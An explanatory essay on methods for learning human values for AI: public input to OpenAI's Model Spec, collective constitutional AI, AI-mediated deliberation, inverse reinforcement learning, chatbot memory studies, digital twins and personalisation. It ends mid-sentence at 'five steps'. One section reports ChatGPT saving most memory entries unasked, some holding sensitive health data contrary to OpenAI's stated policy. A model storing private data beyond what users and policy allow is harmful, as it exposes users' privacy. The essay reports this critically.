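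OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the answers of a much larger group.

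OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. Reviewers also considered dangers that participants could not see from single conversations, including whether looser rules would make mass manipulation possible. Someone might reasonably approve of one tailored political message without considering what would happen if a model wrote millions of them.

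This is a sensible reason for not treating rankings as votes, but it also means that OpenAI decided which public preferences counted. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it lists this among the study's limits, along with the small sample, the bias from requiring English, and the influence of its choice of prompts. It also accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

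### Writing an AI's principles by vote

An earlier experiment let participants propose the rules themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) builds on constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses against a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what those principles should be. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

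Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted. The researchers then chose which statements to keep by their group-aware consensus, not just their overall popularity. This measure multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement, so it favours statements that both groups accept. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.45. If 80% of each group agree with it, it has 80%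 support overall but scores 0.64.

Polis sorts people into groups entirely by how they voted, so it needs a record of which votes came from the same person, but not anyone's name, age or religion.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was about 0.72. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

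Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On a test based on opinion polls, however, its answers resembled those of every American political group less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People can want an AI to be impartial without being impartial themselves, so a model that follows their principles may resemble them less.

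The experiment has weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. The researchers decided which statements were irrelevant, where to set the cut-off and how to merge similar ideas. They also had no direct way to measure how closely the trained model followed its constitution.

### What deliberation adds to a poll

Polls and rankings mostly record first reactions. In deliberation, people hear arguments and give considered views, but this has traditionally been hard to organise for large numbers of people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a "trilemma", identified by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which equality, mass participation and deliberation conflict with one another. A national vote can achieve equality and mass participation without deliberation, while a citizens' assembly can achieve equality and deliberation but only among a small number of people.

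Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to make deliberation cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with groups of about five people. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the leading drafts. Participants ranked these, then wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

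To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and appointed one member of each as mediator, with a bonus if the group preferred that person's statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform an expert.

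Participants also preferred the revised statements to the original ones in 64% to 68% of cases. This might have been because they had put effort into criticising the originals, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine read only some of them. People still ranked the statements that took account of criticism more highly. Revision also gave minority opinions more weight. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones.

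The machine needs only a paragraph and a criticism from each person, and no record of their past behaviour. But the fairness of the simulated ballot depends on how well the machine predicts people's votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These people would then have less influence, even though everyone formally has an equal vote.

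### Whether considered views differ from first answers

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions before and after deliberation. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of four people in 100 moving from the minority to the majority. In a separate experiment, agreement did not change when participants only read one another's opinions and saw no group statements.

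The researchers then recruited a representative sample of 200 British residents for a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

A developer who relied on people's first answers about the asylum policy would have found a majority against it, but after deliberation a bare majority supported it. The sample of 200 people was too small to establish what most of Britain would think after deliberating. Still, the comparison suggests that when people are asked can matter as much as who is asked.

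Participants' changes of mind were not necessarily improvements. In the main experiments, opinion moved towards the initial majority more often than towards the minority, which could reflect either persuasion or conformity. The assembly heard no expert evidence. Participants gave their final answers immediately after the sessions, so the changes may not have lasted. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the changes.

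Follow-up questions can also bring out a different answer without any debate. Many people in Anthropic's interviews first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would enable, some said they wanted more time with their families. Someone who asks for help with email may therefore really want to leave work on time. But asking people about their deeper hopes may invite them to give a nobler answer. Interviews like these collect far more personal information than a ranking does, and removing names from the transcripts may not hide who was interviewed.

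### Representing several views at once

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a group can endorse. Fish and colleagues instead produce a short list of statements that may contradict one another, each representing a share of the population. They call their approach generative social choice because it combines voting theory with a language model that can write new options.

Suppose five statements are to summarise the opinions of 100 people, so each should represent 20. The language model first looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. The 20 who like it most are matched to it, and the process repeats with the other 80. If the model carries out each step perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that whenever 20 or more people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one of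 them is matched to a statement they rate at least that highly. The guarantee covers even statements that nobody proposed.

Fish and colleagues used the method to condense 100 Americans' views on abortion policy into five statements. They then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. In this second group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The second group had not contributed to the statements, so the result is evidence that a small sample can describe the opinions of people outside it.

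Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove that a version of the guarantee still holds when the language model makes mistakes, as real ones do, and that it weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also limit the total number of words rather than the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a summary that gives each opinion one sentence makes them look equally common. Their rule would give the majority opinion 90 words out of 100. Their system represented people better than four alternatives in tests on drug reviews and a public discussion of city improvements.

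However, proportional space does little to protect very rare views. With five statements, a group must make up 20% of the population to be entitled to one. With a limit of 100 words, a ten-word statement needs the support of 10%, and an opinion held by one person in 100 gets only one word. A developer who wants to hear from people with such views has to seek them out.

### Choosing whom to ask next

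Some researchers try to ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding and Gao, 2026) presents a system that chooses both the next question and whom to ask. The system uses a language model to estimate which question would be most informative, then fills in the missing answers from those of similar participants.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way for a developer to have an AI predict most people's preferences from their profiles and pay for real answers only where they are most useful. The method scores each possible question by multiplying three things: how wrong the AI's prediction is likely to be, how much priority the developer gives the person, and how badly the training data represents that person so far.

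When the researchers bought real answers for 20% of comparisons, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained only on predictions and one trained on every real answer. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%. In one test, the researchers doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of people, and more than a third of the questions went to them. The data then represented that group much better, but represented the population as a whole, and especially the worst-served people, less well.

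The models in these tests learned from the artificial preferences of invented people, so the figures may not carry over to real people. The method also requires a developer to have a profile of each person before deciding whether to ask them anything, whereas a developer can draw a random sample without knowing anything about what people think. The method saves questions by inferring more about the people who aren't asked.

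### Whether a sample can speak for everyone

Even if a sample is perfectly representative, one can object that its members have no right to decide for anyone else. If 1,000 people say a chatbot should discuss abortion in a certain way, it isn't obvious why the rest of the population should accept their answer.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the answer depends on the annotators' role. If they are an extension of the designers, their job is to judge responses as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In a 2022 paper on the InstructGPT model, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences. They also selected annotators partly for agreement with their own judgements.

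Annotators can instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, but they aren't disobeying anyone. Annotators need authority for their decision itself to give designers a reason to act, even when the designers disagree with it.

By this classification, OpenAI's 2025 study collected evidence, because the company's reviewers could reject any proposal. A 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked their priorities for AI safety also collected evidence. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it promised to consider and respond to the findings without promising to adopt them.

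Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority over other people, but suggests that a group chosen by lot might. Some political philosophers argue that legislators should be selected at random rather than elected, and a representative group of annotators could similarly act as a "mini-legislature". The designers would also have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions. A company that advertises public input but keeps the final say risks what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", because it appears to share the blame for harm while retaining most of the control.

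Selection by lot answers part of the objection by giving everyone the same chance of being heard, which an open invitation to existing users does not. But the people left out have not agreed to let the group decide for them, and many of those drawn may refuse to take part. People drawn from one country also have no obvious authority over users elsewhere. Leaving decisions to AI companies also has a consent problem, since only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted those companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

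Coyne thinks a mini-legislature's authority is most appropriate for political controversies, where people reasonably disagree and the outcome affects them all. Not every decision needs one. A company can reasonably choose its chatbot's tone, and checking a medicine dose requires evidence. Even in political controversies, binding decisions make it less clear who is answerable when the chatbot causes harm.

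The organisers of an authoritative panel would need little information about the population: a list of people to draw from and, if they wanted the panel to match the population, a few facts such as age and region. They would not need to know anything about the opinions of the people they did not select.

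## Inferring values from behaviour and personal records

Surveys and panels capture only what people can put into words when someone asks. Few parents would think to tell a household robot not to vacuum while the baby sleeps, but a robot that had watched them tiptoe past the cot for a week could work it out. Behaviour also reveals the preferences of people who never answer surveys, including needs that no questionnaire covers. These are the main reasons to think a well-aligned AI should know a great deal about people's lives.

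The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known version of this case. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that designers cannot list every goal and exception that matters to people, let alone weigh them correctly. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

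By this standard, societies now learn very little about what their members want. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, an essay on Russell's 2019 book, describes his disdain for elections in which each voter contributes "one byte of information" every few years. Russell's principles don't limit which behaviour a machine may observe or who may keep records of it. But they also don't require surveillance, since answering a question is behaviour that a machine can learn from.

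### From watching to teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what someone values from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a commuter walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, the method looks for scores that would make this the best available route.

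Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that scores everything equally. Early methods chose the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods assumed that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about choices between two replies. These methods require a record of people's actions and the situations in which they took them, but not direct access to their thoughts.

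*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this approach. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a coffee drinker would want coffee for itself, and people who simply go about their business are often poor teachers. The paper therefore describes an assistance game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, but each can see what the other does.

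In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Making two paperclips gives the human the most immediate value, 1.04. But a robot that started with no idea of the human's preference would conclude that paperclips were probably much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the immediate value is 0.04 lower, but the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

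Assistance games support asking people as much as watching them, because one deliberately informative action can be more useful than ordinary behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its belief about the human's reward. It does not need to keep the history behind that belief, although a detailed belief about someone's values is a kind of profile. The model includes only one human, and the paper leaves groups with competing aims to later work.

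### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even a perfect observer of people's behaviour can misjudge what they want when they are misinformed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to have the box with the diamond.

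Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky's first version also weighed the strength of preferences, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The later Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the idea for extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it to complicated targets.

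Such an AI would need far more information than a person's behaviour provides. Yudkowsky suggests that it might use "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of a person's mind. In one example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people. Someone who had only watched Fred could easily miss that his real motive is hatred, and that he would reject the wish if the hatred faded. The AI discovers both by examining his mind, so it leaves the killing out of his volition.

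The proposal gives some protection to people who don't want such treatment. It counts only the desires that a person would want counted, and the AI should stop if it predicts that people would not want a machine to predict them. But the AI can discover this objection only by predicting them, so they lose their privacy before it can respect their wishes.

Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for humans. He says a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because people predict one another badly and are too inclined to interfere. The staff of a chatbot company seem closer to that helper than to a superintelligence.

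### Why a complete record would not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer if it had an accurate description of what a person would do in every situation. They treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

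Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and throws half the packet away every night. He might want to smoke but feel guilty in the evenings, or he might want to quit but give in at the shop. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer won't distinguish them. If he tells his family that he wants to quit, that is also behaviour, and an AI still has to infer whether it reveals what he values or he only says it to please them.

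Armstrong and Mindermann first show that a complete record, on its own, is consistent with any values. Even if the man wanted above all to be ill, there is a possible planner that would produce his actual behaviour, such as one that produces it whatever his values are. An earlier theorem by other researchers implies that, whatever the machine does to help him, he could have values by which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

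The obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The man values nothing and just behaves as he does.
- He values doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
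- He values avoiding exactly what he does at each moment, and always fails.

A program that has a description of the man's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of these explanations. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because applying the explanation's planner to its values has to reproduce the behaviour.

A realistic explanation of people's behaviour has to include details such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make realistic explanations more complex than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones.

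Simplicity also cannot distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. One explanation of the man's behaviour is that he wants to quit but often gives in. In a second explanation, all of his values are reversed, and his planner pursues the reverse of whatever values it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the second explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly more complex than the first.

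Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values can fit the record of a person's behaviour. Their results about simplicity assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this partly with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person.

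Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people value. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. One approach they consider promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

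Noisy rationality is already an assumption of this kind, and it works well for many simple tasks. But if people make the same mistake repeatedly, a robot relying on this assumption interprets the mistake as a preference, so the man who gives in every morning appears to want his cigarettes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to solve assistance games without assuming the human is rational. Even so, the robot needs some model of how people choose before it can learn from their choices.

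Once a developer has made an assumption about people's errors, more records can narrow down what those people value. But if the developer doesn't know which of a man's actions are mistakes, another year of his shopping records won't help. Asking him might help, if the developer is willing to assume that his answer reflects what he values.

### What chatbots infer and store

Many users tell chatbots a lot about themselves, though no chatbot company has a complete record of anyone's behaviour. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between memory, which stores facts taken from what someone wrote, and inference, which goes beyond them. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a language model could make a plausible guess about their job, their health and how they get on with their manager, even though they described none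 of these. The paper cites earlier research in which models inferred sensitive attributes from text and images, and personality traits from chatbot conversations.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries, short notes that ChatGPT saves for use in later conversations. The researchers searched the messages that led to these entries for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They found such a request for only 4% of entries and classed the other 96% as initiated by ChatGPT. This may slightly overstate ChatGPT's share, because users can ask it to remember something in other words.

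The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the entries using definitions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It found personal data in 28% of entries and especially sensitive data, most often about health, in 7%. More than half of the participants had at least one such sensitive entry. OpenAI's policy was for ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless a user explicitly asked. These percentages are rough, because in a check of 100 entries GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

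The model also labelled 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and its labels for this category matched the annotators' 93% of the time. About three quarters of these entries recorded desires, while fewer recorded emotions or beliefs. One described a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. Such details could help a chatbot give better advice, but they also make the stored notes much more revealing than a list of favourite restaurants.

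On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memory entries. Dash and colleagues describe this result as 84% of entries being directly grounded in what users said, but it measures word overlap. The overlap was 47% when the comparison included only the message that triggered the entry.

A separate test gives a better idea of accuracy. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased by users, 14% as following logically from what users had said, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess that may be wrong if the request was for somebody else.

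Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern in a larger group. Of 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, more than 95% were created without an explicit request. A language model classified 41% of the entries as containing health information, compared with 21% of the conversations in the study.

However, most of the health-related entries contained only background details such as age or occupation. The same share of entries and conversations, 3.6%, posed a high or extreme privacy risk. But memory can present a temporary problem as a lasting one, for example by recording that the user "experiences" a cough. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older system of separate entries. OpenAI has since announced a process called "dreaming", which runs in the background and builds a picture of the user from many conversations.

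A chatbot can sometimes help without learning anything personal about the user. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. Users can still get general advice this way, but those who want advice fitted to their own history would have to share some of it.

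### How well digital twins predict people

If a detailed profile captures what someone values, it should help predict their answers to new questions. A digital twin is a language model given information about a person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies, with 164 outcomes in total.

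The study measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The study also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
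| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full profile made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, though it helped somewhat with telling people apart. Even then, the correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

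The twins were not very good at predicting group averages either. Their average error was 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. On 94% of outcomes, the twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so a developer who relied on them would serve some people worse than others.

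The twins' answers were also more favourable to profiling than those of the people they represented. They described online ad targeting as less intrusive and were more accepting of hiring algorithms. A company that used digital twins to predict whether people would let it build such twins could therefore get a misleadingly favourable answer.

Earlier tests were more encouraging. In one, twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues point out that this test used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the underlying model's training data. But profiles do help with some questions. The full profile raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 on one measure of how much people felt a lack of control. Results also depend on the model and how it uses the profile, so this study doesn't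 set a limit on what future twins could do.

### Letting an AI speak for its user

Some researchers have gone beyond prediction and let an AI take part in decisions on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that extends the idea of the Habermas Machine. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join debates without them. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals. A voting rule then combines the rankings to choose a statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written.

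Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 for the notes-only opinions and 0.649 for the interview-based ones, on a measure with a maximum of 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes alone began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were slightly more alike than those of agents with shorter notes. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and people can hold similar views. Still, the result suggests that asking about the issue at hand may help more than building a longer profile.

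Only 8 of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but many debates take place without the user's knowledge, and the site emails users only once a week, about one of their agent's actions. The right to correct an AI representative does little to protect people who don't know what it has said.

Voting may be an easier task, because the possible choices are known in advance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the two main candidates' programmes. The research team trained language models on some of these choices and tested them on others. The models predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumed left-wing and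 right-wing voters always preferred the policies of the candidate from their own side.

Adding the models' predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. Used this way, the models supplement real answers and don't have to represent any one person perfectly. The task was easier for the Brazilian models than for Peng and colleagues' twins, because the Brazilian models predicted more choices of the kind they were trained on. Neither result shows that people would accept an AI's vote as their own.

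### Studying conversations only in aggregate

A developer can learn from how people use a chatbot without building a profile of anyone. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation while leaving out identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions only of groups that include enough different users.

Zaman and Hoque's study of health disclosures also worked largely with totals. Participants agreed to donate their chat histories, software removed names and locations, and the researchers ran the analysis on their own computers. They could then report, for example, that high-risk disclosures were more common in Brazil than in India, without publishing anyone's messages.

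This approach gives a developer the kind of knowledge it would get from a survey, without relying on people to describe their own habits. But a machine still has to read the private conversations, so users must trust whoever runs it. A minimum group size protects people with unusual concerns but hides those concerns from the developer. The logs include only people who use the product. A developer can't tell from knowing that many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms whether they want it to act as a doctor or can't afford to see one.

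### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The participants were mostly comfortable with the 215 inferences they rated, giving an average of 4 out of 5, and reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were most uncomfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for those that were neither. Accuracy alone did not make an inference acceptable. Participants thought 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate were not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt that a correct inference about legal records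 and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation".

Comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.8 for the chatbot company, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that could act on the user's behalf. This fits contextual integrity, though one participant defended the company's access because they had knowingly given up some privacy for help with emails, which is closer to the control view.

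The sample was small, and people who are very worried about privacy may be less likely to upload their chat history for a study. Participants also knew exactly what the tool had inferred, which ordinary users usually don't. Their comfort is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the same inferences if they couldn't see them.

### What EU law says about inferences

The GDPR treats any information about an identifiable person, including an inference, as personal data. Article 9 forbids organisations to process data revealing such things as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

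The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could deduce the orientation from the name. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the ban applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

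Neither case was about a chatbot's memory. But by the same reasoning, a company that stored a guess about someone's illness based on a request for help with a sick-leave email would probably need explicit consent or another exception, even if the guess was wrong.

The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which is how participants in Dash and colleagues' study got their memory entries. The right is less useful when a model makes an inference while writing a reply and never stores it, because the user has no entry to find.

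## How much an AI must know about one person to adapt to them

A chatbot can adapt to its user with far less information than ChatGPT's memory holds. Most methods of personalisation rely on people's tastes overlapping. If some people like short, casual replies and others like long, formal ones, a developer can learn from many users that length and formality matter. The chatbot then has to learn only how long and how formal a new user likes replies to be.

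### A user as a short list of weights

In the simplest version, the model scores each reply on a few shared directions, f1, f2 and so on, and gives each user a weight for every direction. A user's reward for a reply is then

reward = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + …

Suppose f1 is length, from 0 for short to 1 for long, and f2 is formality, from 0 for casual to 1 for formal. A user with weights of −2 on length and 1 on formality dislikes length and mildly likes formality. For this user, a short formal reply scores 1 and a long casual one scores −2. The difference is 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user will choose the short formal reply 95% of the time.

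A developer who doesn't know the weights could ask three questions:

- Long and formal, or short and formal? The user picks the short reply.
- Short and formal, or short and casual? The user picks the formal reply.
- Long and formal, or short and casual? The user picks the short casual reply.

The first answer suggests a negative weight on length, the second a positive weight on formality, and the third that length matters more than formality. The developer estimates the weights by finding the values that make these answers most likely, with a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, the estimates would grow without limit because the three answers are consistent. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, the estimates are −0.69 for length and 0.11 for formality. With these weights, the model predicts a 69% chance that the user prefers the short formal reply to the long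 casual one. The true figure is 95%, so the estimates from three answers have the right signs but understate the strength of the user's preferences.

The developer has to link the three answers, but all it needs to keep afterwards is two numbers.

### How many answers the main methods need

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses this weighted sum in a method called PReF. A neural network is first trained to find the directions, using comparisons labelled by annotator. For each new user, PReF then chooses questions about the preferences it is least certain of. If it has a good estimate of someone's taste in length but not in formality, it generates two replies that differ mainly in formality. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

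With simulated users, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. The paper describes these figures as win rates over an unpersonalised model in one place and as a measure of how well the method predicts choices in another. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

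A few of a person's choices can also be more useful than their written instructions. On a version of PRISM with simulated ratings added, replies that followed participants' own written instructions beat unpersonalised replies 62% of the time. With PReF, the figure was 77% after five choices. A language model judged which replies were better, so the result may not hold for the participants themselves.

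Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier method, variational preference learning (VPL), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They train one network to compress a user's answers into a latent variable, a short list of numbers standing for whatever unseen facts about the user explain their choices. The reward model uses those numbers when it scores a reply, and the method does not assume a weighted sum.

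The researchers tested VPL on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, using only pairs of replies on which the two types could disagree. With two to eight answers per user, VPL predicted 75% to 76% of choices, compared with about 50% for a single shared model. With four types of user, its accuracy fell to 61%. VPL still beat the shared model when the researchers flipped a quarter of each user's answers to simulate carelessness. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, VPL matched PReF after five answers but levelled off at 80%.

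In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the choices of many simulated people, then put a user's earlier choices into its prompt instead of using a separate list of numbers. The personalised replies beat unpersonalised ones 66% of the time after one choice, 72% after four and 83% after eight. Eight choices between two replies can distinguish at most 2^8, or 256, kinds of user, so the model was sorting people into broad types.

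In a test with 50 real people, FSPO won 68% of comparisons after each person gave nine answers. The researchers also used participants' age group, continent and gender to select the questions, so the test relied on more personal information than the nine answers. The questions were about everyday matters such as travel, so the test gives little evidence about whether nine answers would be enough to adapt to someone's moral or political views.

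After nine to fifteen answers, real people preferred the adapted reply to the ordinary one in about two thirds of comparisons. A method that had learned nothing would win half. This is a useful improvement, but people still preferred the ordinary reply about a third of the time.

### Learning the directions from anonymous answers

PReF, VPL and FSPO all learn from a crowd whose answers are linked. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, set out to remove that requirement. They published their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), in October 2026. They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks rather than chatbots, so its users compare trajectories, which are records of what a vehicle or robot did over a short period. It works in five steps:

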